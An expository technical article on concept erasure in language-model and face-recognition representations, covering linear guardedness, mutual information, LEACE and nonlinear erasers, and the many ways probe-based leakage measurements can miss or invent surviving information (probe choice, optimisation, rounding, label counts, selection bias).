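# Measuring how much concept information survives an erasure intervention

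## What concept erasure does and what leftover information means

Concept erasure methods remove one chosen attribute from a machine-learning model's internal vectors while changing the rest of their content as little as possible. A language model represents each text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A classifier can often use those numbers to identify attributes the model was not explicitly trained to record, such as the gender or race of the person a text describes. Engineers erase such attributes to keep them out of later decisions, or to stop anyone who obtains the vectors from inferring them. Researchers also erase attributes to see how the model's behaviour changes. All of these uses depend on measuring how much of the attribute remains after the edit, which is easy to get wrong.

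Concept erasure is usually tested on a collection of short online biographies. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gathered 397,340 of them from web crawls, covering twenty-eight occupations, and used the pronouns in each to assign a binary gender label. They deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. The sample had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier that used only which words occur reached 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network reached 68.2%. Some of the remaining words, such as "husband" and "mother", indicate gender directly, and so many others correlate with it that deleting them all would remove most of the text.

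Concept erasure deletes information from the vector instead of the text. When BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, processes Nancy Lee's biography, its last layer produces a vector of several hundred numbers. That vector is the *representation*, X, and gender is the *concept*, Z. The *eraser* is a transformation, estimated from labelled examples (the *fitting data*), that turns X into an edited vector. A *probe* is a new classifier trained on the edited vectors to predict gender. *Leakage* is how far the probe's score exceeds a stated baseline, most simply the score from always guessing the more common label. The probe stands in for the real concern, an *adversary*, such as someone who has obtained a leaked file of vectors and wants to know which people in it are women.

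### Linear guardedness and equal means

The best-understood guarantee concerns linear probes, which multiply each coordinate by a weight, add up the results and add a constant. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) calls a concept linearly guarded when, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is a penalty for a prediction given the true label. It is convex if the penalty at the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. The log loss used to train most classifiers is convex.

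Their central result is that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector. For gender, the condition is

E(X | Z = woman) = E(X | Z = man).

If the women's and men's biographies have the same mean vector, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss over the women's biographies is at least the loss of its average prediction for them. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction equals its prediction at the women's mean vector. The same is true for the men. Since the two means are equal, the two average predictions are too, and always guessing that value does at least as well as the predictor.

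To prove the converse, let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, let p be the share of women, and suppose that no linear predictor has a lower expected log loss than always predicting p. Then the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights must be zero at that constant prediction. This gradient is −Cov(X, Z), and the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the class means, so the class means must be equal.

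LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the standard linear eraser and follows directly from the theorem. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, projects away the part that covaries with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. Of all affine edits that equalise the class means, this one moves the vectors least in mean squared distance. On BERT representations of the biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that logistic regression, the usual linear probe, fell to chance on gender, while accuracy on occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE estimates the means from its fitting data, so the guarantee covers those examples and does not automatically extend to new ones.

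### Entropy, log loss and mutual information

Equal means describe only averages. Defining complete removal requires a quantity that does not depend on the type of classifier used, and information theory provides one.

The *entropy* of the concept measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks at the representation:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

With equal numbers of men and women it is 1 bit. The *log loss* of a probe on one example is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the probe gave to the true label. A probe that answers "50% woman" every time pays 1 bit per biography. A probe that gives the right label 90% pays 0.15 bits, and one that gives it 10% pays 3.3. Write H(Z | X) for the lowest expected log loss that any predictor whatever could reach from X. The *mutual information* is the saving:

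I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X).

The mutual information between X and Z is zero only if they are statistically independent, meaning that the women's vectors and the men's vectors follow the same distribution. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) bases its definition of perfect erasure on this condition. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) also starts from it, but then considers only a stated class of predictors instead of any predictor, which gives a weaker quantity called usable information.

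Independence is a much stronger condition than linear guardedness. For a vector of several hundred coordinates, linear guardedness amounts to several hundred equations, one per coordinate, while independence constrains the whole shape of the two clouds of points. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes the difference in terms of test functions. Linear guardedness requires that no weighted sum of the coordinates correlates with the concept. Independence requires that no function of the representation correlates with it, including squares, products of coordinates and anything a neural network might compute.

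*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the equal-means theorem from linear to polynomial predictors. A quadratic predictor does no better than a constant guess if the classes have the same means and covariances. The same holds for a cubic predictor if the classes also have the same third moments, and the pattern continues for higher degrees.

A useful representation often cannot have zero mutual information with the erased concept. In the test portion of the biographies, 14.6% of surgeons are women. Anyone who can tell from a vector that a person is a surgeon can guess "man" and be right about 85% of the time, so a representation that fully reveals occupation cannot be independent of gender. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter version of this argument for face recognition, where a vector that identifies a person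 also determines their gender label if each person has only one.

In another respect, the condition is stricter than an adversary's actual abilities justify. Belrose and colleagues point out that a vector could in principle hold the label in encrypted form. Mutual information would then be at its maximum, but no feasible classifier could use it. Estimating I(X; Z) from samples of high-dimensional vectors is also hard, which is one reason most evaluations report the performance of particular probes.

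### A case with equal means and plenty of information

The gap shows up when the representation is a single number x. Suppose two classes are equally common and x is normally distributed with mean 0 in both, with variance 1 in the narrow class and 9 in the wide class. The means are equal, so the concept is linearly guarded. Given enough data, logistic regression on x learns a weight of zero and predicts a probability of 50% for every example. Its accuracy is 50% and its cross-entropy loss is the full 1 bit per example.

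Now give the probe x² instead. The class averages of x² are 1 and 9, so the squared value covaries with the label even though x does not. A value far from zero probably came from the wide class, and the exact log-odds in its favour are

(4/9)x² − ln 3.

This is the one-dimensional form of a textbook fact that *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2019) derives in general: two normal classes with unequal covariances have a quadratic boundary between them. Here the odds are even where x² = (9/4) ln 3 ≈ 2.47, that is, at |x| ≈ 1.57. The best rule is to call everything inside that distance narrow and everything outside it wide. It is right for 88.4% of the narrow class and 60.0% of the wide class, for an accuracy of

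(88.4% + 60.0%) / 2 = 74.2%.

No other rule does better, because the odds depend on x only through its square. The lowest possible log loss is about 0.73 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.27 bits out of a possible 1, none of which the linear probe can recover.

Descriptions of linear erasure often omit that a threshold on x can still partly separate the classes. Ignoring log loss and labeling everything above 1.57 wide and everything below it narrow gives 62.1% accuracy, because about 30% of the wide class lies above the threshold, against 6% of the narrow class. This rule is a linear classifier in the everyday sense, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses and so doesn't apply to accuracy. The claim that "no linear classifier can detect the concept" therefore goes further than what Belrose and colleagues proved. Equal means force the average linear score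 to be the same in both classes, but they don't limit the share of each class that falls above a threshold.

Real representations behave much like the toy example. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) applied LEACE to representations from thirteen language models for three concepts, including gender in the biographies, and then trained a small neural network as the probe. The probe's accuracy was on average 18 to 19 percentage points above that of guessing the majority class. LEACE brought it to within half a point of that baseline in only five of the thirty-nine pairings of model and concept. Also removing the leading differences in covariance between the classes, the counterpart of 1 against 9 above, reduced the average excess to about 9 points. So removing those few covariance directions eliminated roughly half of what this probe could still detect after LEACE, and the rest was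 in the remaining covariance differences, in higher moments, or in both.

### Missed leakage and spurious leakage

An evaluation can go wrong in two directions. The first is *missed leakage*, where concept information remains but the evaluation fails to find it. In the toy case, for example, the linear probe detects nothing although 0.27 bits remain. A weak probe is not the only cause. He et al. note that a linear probe trained to its optimum on the same data used to fit LEACE must perform at chance by construction, so the result is not evidence about new data. Some erasers train against their own classifier, and Öztürk et al. warn that this classifier can perform at chance while a newly trained attacker still predicts the attribute. They therefore define leakage by the strongest attacker.

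*Spurious leakage* is apparent concept information that comes from the test set-up and was never in the original representation. The eraser itself can introduce it, as happened with a quadratic eraser that Quirke and Belrose built, which applies a different transformation to each class. Pixel values have fixed limits, so they lie within a box. The eraser skews that box into a different shape for each class, and the shape can identify the label. Some modern image networks learned to use this. After a long stretch of slow progress, their loss dropped suddenly, and they predicted the class better than networks trained on the unedited images. The eraser had equalised means and covariances as intended but had also added a new signal, so the result doesn't show that erasure failed to remove the original one.

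A more flexible probe is less likely to miss concept information that survives erasure, but more likely to fit an artefact.

Any leakage figure depends on the choice of probe, data split, score, baseline and statistical test. For example, Simai and colleagues report gender accuracy of around 56% on erased BERT representations of the biographies and describe it as approximately chance.

1. The figure belongs to the *probe* that produced it. A linear model and a neural network can differ by many points on the same vectors, as they do after LEACE.
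2. The *data split* settles which examples served to fit the eraser, to train the probe and to score it. Only *held-out data*, used neither to fit the eraser nor to train or select the probe, can show how much a probe would recover from new biographies.
3. Accuracy is one *score* among several. The leftover signal in the toy case is 24 points of accuracy or 0.27 bits, depending on the unit, and neither number converts directly into the other.
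4. Against a *baseline* of 50%, as in the balanced sample of De-Arteaga and colleagues, 56% means six points of leakage. If 55% of the biographies described men, it would mean one point.
5. The *test* has to separate a real excess from luck. A probe that has learned nothing will still score 58% or more on a hundred balanced held-out biographies about one time in fifteen. On ten thousand it practically never will.

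## Probe families and what each can read

Two probes trained on the same erased vectors can give almost completely different results. Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE to face embeddings, the 512-number vectors that a face-recognition network computes from photographs, and trained several kinds of probe on the result. They tested each probe on photographs of people who were not in its training data and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class it labeled correctly, averaged over the classes. Random guessing would score 50% for gender and 25% for the four ethnicity groups they used.

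| Probe | Gender, unedited | Gender, after LEACE | Ethnicity, unedited | Ethnicity, after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.1% | 48.0% | 41.2% | 26.0% |
| Neural network | 95.8% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| 51 nearest neighbours | 95.5% | 95.4% | 83.7% | 81.1% |

LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy to chance but barely changed the neural network's. Logistic regression had reached only 65.1% on gender before erasure. Most of the gender information in these vectors was never available to a linear probe, so a linear eraser had little to remove. Someone who tested with logistic regression alone would have reported complete erasure when 46 points of leakage remained.

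### Linear probes

Logistic regression has a convex loss, so training it for long enough reaches the best weights. This makes a chance-level result easier to interpret than one from a neural network, which may only have trained badly. The main setting that matters is the penalty on large weights, which most software applies by default. If the concept lies in a direction where the vectors hardly vary, the probe needs a large weight to detect it, and the penalty keeps that weight small. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance reduces the problem.

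Linear probes miss differences in spread, like the one between the narrow and wide classes in the previous section, and interactions between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is whether their signs agree. Both class means are zero and neither coordinate alone helps predict the label, but their product always gives it.

PFRNet, a 2020 method for erasing information from face representations, shows how this can mislead. It trains a network to equalise the average value and the average square of each coordinate across groups, and its developers tested it with logistic regression. When Öztürk and colleagues rebuilt it and raised the weight on this equalising term from 0 to 0.1, logistic regression's accuracy on ethnicity fell from 37.0% to 28.8%, but their strongest probe still reached 88.5%. Equalising squares one coordinate at a time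 does not constrain products of different coordinates, and the sign-agreement concept depends on such products.

### Kernel machines and nearest neighbours

A kernel machine scores a new vector by its similarity to the training vectors, counting similarity to one class for and similarity to the other against. The usual similarity is the radial basis function,

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²),

which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. The resulting boundary can curve or break into separate pieces, so the probe can detect both a difference in spread and sign agreement.

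The machine's behaviour depends heavily on γ. With 512 coordinates rescaled to variance 1, the squared distance between two vectors averages 1,024. A common default sets γ to 1/512, which puts the typical similarity at e⁻², or about 0.14. If γ is ten times larger, the similarity drops to about two billionths, so each vector is similar only to itself and the machine memorises its training set. If γ is ten times smaller than the default, the similarity is 0.82 and the boundary is nearly straight.

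Kernel machines also take a lot of compute to fit. Öztürk and colleagues fitted theirs on 86,000 vectors and their neural network on about 3.1 million. Even so, the kernel machine was the strongest probe in 46 of the 196 configurations of earlier erasers that they tested. In 36 of those 46, the eraser had reduced the number of dimensions. Distances are probably more informative when fewer irrelevant coordinates contribute to them.

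Nearest-neighbour probes need no training, so they cannot fail to converge. They give a new vector the most common label among the labelled vectors most similar to it. The number of neighbours used affects accuracy. In the narrow-and-wide example, using a single neighbour gives an accuracy of about 65.5% even with unlimited data, whereas using many approaches the best possible 74.2%.

Class balance also affects nearest-neighbour probes. In the face data, 77% of the reference vectors belonged to people labelled Caucasian, so the raw vote nearly always went to that group. On embeddings reduced to their 42 main directions of variation, the raw vote among 51 neighbours scored 26.6% on ethnicity, barely above chance. Dividing each group's votes by its share of the references raised the score to 37.6%.

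A nearest-neighbour vote can still miss a concept that accounts for only a small part of the distance between vectors. After erasure with PASS, a 2021 method that trains against a group of classifiers, the neural network still recovered gender at 91.0%, while the vote among 51 neighbours reached only 69.1%, even with the correction.

### Neural networks and boosted trees

A multilayer perceptron, the standard small neural network, stacks layers that each compute weighted sums and then set the negative ones to zero or shrink them. With enough units it can approximate any continuous boundary, but what it learns to detect in practice depends on its depth, the number of passes through the data, the scaling of the inputs and the weighting of the classes. A badly trained one can score at chance even when concept information has plainly survived the erasure. Öztürk and colleagues used one with four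 hidden layers of 1,024 units, and it was their strongest probe in 127 of the 196 configurations.

Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. Every split compares one coordinate with a threshold, so rescaling a coordinate changes nothing. Boosted trees do well on tables whose columns each have their own meaning. They do worse when the signal is spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates, as it often is in a language model's vectors. Tree depth matters because detecting sign agreement requires two levels. Trees with a single split can only add up separate contributions from each coordinate.

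The choice of probe family sometimes hardly matters. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic regression, boosted trees and three neural networks, one of which had no hidden layer and was therefore also linear. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. On Adult, a table of census records, all five probes recovered the demographic group with an AUROC of 0.93 before erasure and between 0.56 and 0.58 afterwards.

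A fair normalising flow erases a concept by learning reversible transformations intended to give the groups the same distribution. It targets the whole distribution, whereas LEACE targets the means, so there is less reason to expect linear probes to miss the information that remains. On CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, the best probe's score fell from 0.98 to between 0.60 and 0.64, a large reduction that still leaves clear leakage.

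In other cases, only more flexible probes detect the concept. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a tiny network that compresses sixteen input features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, and let the compression step change as well. The length of B's contribution to the four numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023. The AUROC of a logistic-regression probe for B fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but more flexible predictors could still detect B.

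Information about B probably survives in the inputs that contain none of the other fifteen features. These make up about 21% of inputs, because each feature is present in only one input in ten. For these inputs, the four numbers are exactly zero if B is absent and very slightly off zero if it is present. A rule using only that difference would have an AUROC of about 0.68. No linear probe can express this rule, because the slightly displaced points lie in the middle of all the others. Boosted trees are well suited to it, since a threshold works equally well at any scale. Random noise a few times larger than the displacement would hide the difference, so this kind of leakage matters only to someone who can obtain the exact numbers.

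Some leakage escapes all the standard probe families. PE-MIU, a face-protection method, cuts each vector into blocks and stores them in a new random order for every photograph. With sixteen blocks, Öztürk and colleagues predicted gender with 53.0% accuracy using logistic regression, 57.2% using nearest neighbours and 69.6% using the neural network. They then used correlations between the blocks' values to recover the original order. A model fitted to other people's unshuffled vectors put 91.0% of the blocks back in place, which raised gender accuracy to 91.1%, a larger gain than any change of classifier had produced.

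### Why protection against one kernel does not carry over to another

The first attempts to go beyond linear erasure applied linear methods in a different space. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, passed each vector x through a kernel's feature map φ and removed the concept linearly from φ(x). Öztürk and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that an erasure that defeats one nonlinear adversary does not protect against others.

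For example, suppose a kernel has features x and x². In one class x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and in the other it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The averages of x and x² are the same in both classes, so the concept is linearly guarded in that feature space. But the average of x⁴ is 1 in one class and 3 in the other, and a kernel that includes fourth powers can detect the difference. Nearest neighbours separate the classes almost perfectly, because a normal variable almost never equals exactly +1 or −1.

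The radial basis function is a *characteristic* kernel: if the features φ(X) have the same mean in every class, then X has the same distribution in every class. Older kernel erasers don't get this guarantee because, as Akbari and colleagues explain, they only perform linear erasure inside the feature space. The edited features have equal means, but in general they are no longer the features of any actual vector, so the characteristic property does not apply to them. They are only linearly guarded in that one space, and a nonlinear classifier working there can still recover the concept.

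The eraser Obliviator measures dependence on the concept after the edit. It trains an encoder, applies a fresh kernel to the encoder's output, and reduces the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a sum of squared covariances between functions of the output and functions of the concept. With characteristic kernels, HSIC is zero only if the output and concept are independent. However, training only pushes a finite-sample estimate of HSIC towards zero. That estimate is reliable only for reasonably smooth functions, so it can miss a sharply peaked dependence.

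In the face experiments, Öztürk and colleagues directly tested a kernel eraser called fair kernel PCA, which finds the main directions of variation in a kernel's feature space, subject to the groups having equal means. They used a radial basis function and kept 42 dimensions. The neural network then predicted gender with 68.1% accuracy, compared with 68.2% when they kept the 42 main directions of the original vectors without erasure. The kernel eraser lowered logistic regression's accuracy from 53.9% to 51.4%, but otherwise it did no more than discarding dimensions did.

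### Recent nonlinear erasers against several families

Öztürk and colleagues propose TEMPER, an eraser that compresses the face vector with a linear map trained against a classifier with a neural-network part and a linear part. With 42 dimensions and a fairly strong privacy setting, none of their four probe families read gender at more than 51.7%.

In a stripped-down version of the method, with a nonlinear map of 480 dimensions in place of the linear one, the neural-network probe scored 50.0%, logistic regression 50.8% and nearest neighbours 64.3%. Only nearest neighbours, which the eraser had not been trained against, scored well above chance (50%). The edited vectors were nearly useless for recognising faces, so this eraser is impractical, but it would have passed an evaluation that used only the two probe families from training.

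Linear probes are still worth running after nonlinear erasure. At TEMPER's stronger privacy settings, logistic regression was the best probe in 14 of 41 cases, though usually by a small margin. However, when many probes are run, the best of their noisy scores tends to be a little too high. Even with labels shuffled between people, which left no real signal to find, the best score for gender could reach 51.4%.

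The choice of probe can also reverse a ranking. PASS removes gender slightly better than simply keeping the 42 main directions when the probe is logistic regression (52.1% against 53.9%), but far worse when it is a neural network (91.0% against 68.2%). Simai and colleagues and Avitan and colleagues each report beating Obliviator, and this reversal is a reason for caution about such claims to the best nonlinear erasure.

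The two methods need different checks. Avitan and colleagues edit vectors along the gradients of a neural network and retrain that network from scratch every eight rounds. Another neural network would belong to the same family as the one that guided the edits, so testing with trees or nearest neighbours would be more informative. Simai and colleagues minimise HSIC, as Obliviator does. They prove that their eraser removes everything if the independence is exact and the original vector can be perfectly reconstructed from the erased one plus the label, but they don't claim that training meets these conditions. A kernel of a different width would be a fair test of how close training comes to meeting them.

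### Whether a strong probe can produce leakage by itself

All this favours powerful probes, but a well-known objection is that a strong enough probe may learn the concept on its own instead of reading it from the vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which concerns probes for grammar. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same probe to predict those labels from the word vectors. The labels follow no rule, so accuracy on them comes from memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task *selectivity*, and recommended highly selective probes, which favours simple ones.

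Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that to measure how much information the vectors carry, researchers should use the best-performing probe available. Any probe's expected log loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a weaker probe gives a looser bound.

For erasure, the reply is mostly right, because the probe receives only the edited vector and can't predict better on new examples than the vector allows. Öztürk and colleagues prove the same bound for any attacker trained independently of the test set. Evaluators who chose probes for selectivity would tend to pick linear ones, and on the face data the linear probe missed 46 points of leakage. Selectivity matters more when researchers erase a concept to study a model's behaviour, because the model's later layers may be able to use only information that is easy to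 extract.

The objection does hold when the test examples repeat something from the training examples. A network that recognises someone in the face data can recall that person's gender label. On TEMPER's 42-dimensional vectors, the neural network reached 88.7% accuracy on the people it had trained on and 51.7% balanced accuracy on new people. Testing on new photographs of the same people would probably have suggested heavy leakage, even though the vectors held almost no gender signal that generalised to new people.

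A control task for erasure would give each *person* a random label. If the probe still beat chance on the test set, it would be recognising individuals. Putting different people in the training and test sets prevents this, and Öztürk and colleagues also dropped 556 test subjects who shared a name with someone in the training data. Recognition is a real attack if the adversary has labelled photographs of the same people, but the probe's accuracy then reflects how well the vectors identify people more than how well they encode gender.

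### What a probe's training accuracy shows

A large network's failure to fit its own training labels does not necessarily show that the concept has been erased, even though such a network can fit almost anything.

A network that can memorise random labels can fit the true ones whether or not the concept survives, provided the vectors are distinct. If it fails to fit them, either the vectors have become nearly indistinguishable to it or its training went wrong. Only identical vectors would prove that nothing of the concept was left.

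Öztürk and colleagues report a case where one probe failed to find gender information that was still present. An early variant of TEMPER packed all the vectors tightly around one direction. A four-layer network trained on them without rescaling reached 58.6% accuracy on its training data, exactly the share of men in it, and labeled every test photograph male. Another network, with rescaled inputs and weighted classes, scored 70.4% when predicting gender from the same vectors for new people.

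So training accuracy was at its floor where leakage was 20 points, and at 88.7% on the 42-dimensional vectors, which had fewer than two points of leakage. A probe's failure to fit its training data is a reason to check its input scaling and class weighting before drawing any conclusion about the eraser.

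## Probes that fail to find what is there

A suitable probe family guarantees only that some setting of the weights would detect the concept. The evaluator still has to find those weights with a limited number of labeled examples and finite-precision arithmetic. A probe can therefore score at chance on vectors where another probe from the same family detects the concept accurately.

### A classifier trained together with the eraser

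Adversarial training erases a concept by training one network to produce vectors and a second to predict the concept from them, with the first also trained to make the second fail. The second network's accuracy serves as a built-in leakage score, but the vectors may still encode the concept when that accuracy falls to chance.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how misleading that score can be. They worked with tweets. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and ends with a single vector, here of 300 numbers. A small network predicted a task label from the vector: either the tweet's sentiment, which they inferred from emojis and then deleted the emojis, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. Another small network predicted the author's race, gender or age. They call this network the adversary,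 but it is a part of the training procedure and not a party who wants the information, so "co-trained classifier" is clearer. It learned to reduce its own loss, while the encoder learned to minimise

L(task) − λ L(concept), with λ = 1 by default.

The race labels came from a statistical model of each author's location and wording, which used African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for black and white authors. The gender and age labels came from the profiles of 436 users. All the datasets were balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

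For race and sentiment, the co-trained classifier soon dropped to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it stood at 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%. They found a gap in every pairing they tried:

| Task and concept | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, adversarial training | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, adversarial training | Gap to co-trained classifier |
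|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 |

The last column appears to compare distances from 50%, which is why the first row has 5.0 and not 7.0. A two-way classifier with 49% accuracy is as informative as one with 51%, because reversing its answers gives 51% accuracy.

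Adversarial training cut the leakage of race from the sentiment encoder by about three fifths, from 14.5 points to 6.0, but it removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 points of gender leakage. The co-trained classifier was near chance in both cases, so one could not tell from its score that the erasure had mostly worked for race and mostly failed for gender.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the co-trained classifier. Giving it a larger hidden layer helped with gender and age but not with race. Using five co-trained classifiers at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8% for race and 54.1% for gender, but with ten the model could not learn the task. Raising λ from 1 to 5 lowered the new classifier's accuracy for age to 53.2%, but also reduced task accuracy by 3.5 points. When λ was raised to 3 for race, the co-trained classifier came within 0.1 points of chance, but the new classifier's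 accuracy rose to 60.2%. No setting eliminated the leakage. Other researchers later disputed how far these classifiers' success generalises beyond the sample of tweets.

The usual explanation is that the co-trained classifier is chasing a moving target. The encoder only needs to defeat the classifier's current weights, and it can do that by moving the information instead of destroying it. Suppose the vector is a single number that averages +d for one group and −d for the other, and the classifier multiplies it by a weight w. To a first approximation, the classifier's advantage over guessing is proportional to wd. The classifier changes w to increase that product and the encoder changes d to reduce it, so w changes at the rate d, and d at the rate −w. The solution is a circle:

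d = r cos t, w = r sin t, wd = (r²/2) sin 2t.

Over a full cycle the advantage averages zero, so the classifier performs near chance, sometimes slightly below it. But d is zero only for an instant, twice in each cycle, so a new classifier trained on the encoder frozen at almost any other moment will find the difference between the groups. In real training, the curvature of the log loss damps the circle and large training steps widen it, so d may shrink or grow depending on the settings. An encoder with hundreds of coordinates also has many more places to move the information.

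This explanation is probably incomplete. Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting the co-trained classifier periodically and giving it a head start. Either should have helped if the classifier were merely lagging behind, but neither improved on their other methods. They also found that the tweets new classifiers labelled most consistently contained rarer words, which points to a second possible reason. A rare word appears only a few times in training, so the encoder has few chances to remove what the word indicates about the author.

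Later studies found similar gaps. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that adversarial training of age-prediction models steadily weakened the co-trained predictor, but logistic regression could still recover attributes from those models. Öztürk and colleagues tested an early variant of their face eraser at four privacy settings. Across all four, the co-trained classifier scored at most 51.8% on gender, while a separately trained network scored at least 62.2%. Some of that gap comes from a difference in inputs, because the eraser trained on noisy samples of each vector while the separate network received the noise-free version.

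The final version of TEMPER keeps a memory of vectors from the last 256 training batches and trains its classifier on old and new vectors together. Öztürk and colleagues found that removing the memory changed leakage by less than half a point, even though the memory should stop information from returning to a direction the classifier has stopped using. The starting point mattered far more. Raising the privacy weight from 3 to 30 lowered gender leakage from 54.5% to 51.7% when training started from the main directions of variation, but raised it from 54.6% to 65.8% from a random start, even with the memory in place.

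### Poor optimisation and rounding error

Training the probe separately does not help if the training stops far from the best weights. Sharma and Khattar (2026), in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, measured how large this error can be for a linear probe. They applied LEACE to the 512-number vectors that an image network computes, with pairs of classes such as cats and dogs as the concept. A probe trained by gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps, scored about 0.51. A closed-form solver, which computes the best linear weights directly, scored between 0.83 and 0.96. Linear scores before erasure were between 0.87 and nearly 1.00, so most of the information a linear probe could read had survived.

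That happened when both the eraser and the solver used single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. In double precision, which keeps about sixteen, the solver's score also fell to about 0.51. The audit changed both precisions together, so it does not separate their effects. The gradient-trained probe scored about 0.51 in every case, so it could not distinguish a failed erasure from a successful one.

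The likely reason is that rounding leaves a tiny remnant of the difference between the classes, in a direction where the edited vectors barely vary. If the vectors have variance v along that direction and covariance c with the label, the direction's usefulness to an optimal linear probe depends on c²/v. Shrinking the direction by a factor s multiplies c by s and v by s², so the ratio stays the same and the closed-form solver still finds the signal. But plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to 1/v, which grows as 1/s². A remnant a millionth of its original size therefore takes about a trillion times as many steps to find. A penalty on large weights can keep the closed-form solver from finding the remnant too.

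Neural network probes have the same weakness, and published evaluations differ widely in how much they train them. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trained its probes with a learning rate of 0.0001 for at most 20 passes through the data, in batches of 512, which on 100,000 examples is at most about 3,900 small updates. Simai and colleagues used a learning rate thirty times higher, up to 200 passes, and five hidden layers. They warn that the single-layer network common in earlier work would understate leakage. The lighter training may well be enough to detect an obvious signal, but erasure has usually removed that signal already, and a lightly trained probe may miss what remains.

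### Too few labels

A well-trained probe can still miss a weak signal if it has too few examples to learn from. Suppose every coordinate has variance 1 and the two class means lie half a unit apart in an unknown direction. With unlimited labels, the best probe is right 59.9% of the time. With n labels and D coordinates, a probe that weights each coordinate by the observed difference between the classes has an accuracy of about

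Φ(a² / √(a² + D/n)), with a = 0.25,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The D/n term is the error in the estimated direction, and it can swamp the signal:

| Labels | 768 coordinates | 5,376 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 53.0% | 51.2% |
| 7,200 | 56.0% | 52.8% |
| 100,000 | 59.3% | 57.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.8% | 59.5% |

These sizes are realistic. Avitan and colleagues trained their probes on 7,200 examples for language models with up to 5,376 coordinates, and on 1,200 examples for images with 768 coordinates. They had nearly 400,000 biographies for gender, but they used the same sample size for every concept. In the largest model, a probe like the one above would detect under three points of leakage when ten were available.

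Nonlinear signals usually take even more labels to detect. A class difference in the covariance matrix of 768 coordinates could involve any of its 295,296 distinct entries. Avitan and colleagues say their eraser corrects covariances but not higher moments because about 7,000 examples are too few to estimate higher moments reliably. Their probe had about the same number of examples, so it would have had difficulty detecting many differences in those moments.

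A learning curve shows whether a probe had too few labels. The evaluator trains the same probe on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the labels, and plots its held-out score against the number of labels. If the score is still rising at the end, the final score is only a lower bound on what the probe would reach with more labels.

A flat curve is less informative, especially near chance. In the example with 5,376 coordinates, going from 3,600 labels to 7,200 raises accuracy by only 0.8 points, which is less than the typical sampling error on a test set of 2,400. The curve would appear to have levelled off while still seven points below its ceiling.

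### An eraser tuned against the probe that judges it

Erasers have settings, such as how strongly to edit and when to stop, and developers often choose them using a probe's score. If they then publish the same probe's score as their result, they will have favoured settings where that probe does badly. Some of these settings remove the concept, but others leave it in a form the probe cannot detect, like the tightly packed face vectors that a network could not read without rescaled inputs.

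A probe can also miss leakage by chance, especially when the reported result is selected from many measurements. The eraser of Avitan and colleagues edits the vectors in sixty rounds, and they measure leakage after each one. Among the rounds that do acceptable damage to other information, they report the one with measured leakage closest to zero, using the same probe and test examples for both the selection and the result. With 2,400 test examples, an accuracy has a standard error of about one point. If the true leakage were two points in every round, a single measurement would have about a 6% chance of falling within half a point of the baseline, their criterion for "at chance". With sixty independent measurements, at least one would meet the criterion 98% of the time. The measurements are not independent, because they share test examples, but even ten independent ones would give a 48% chance.

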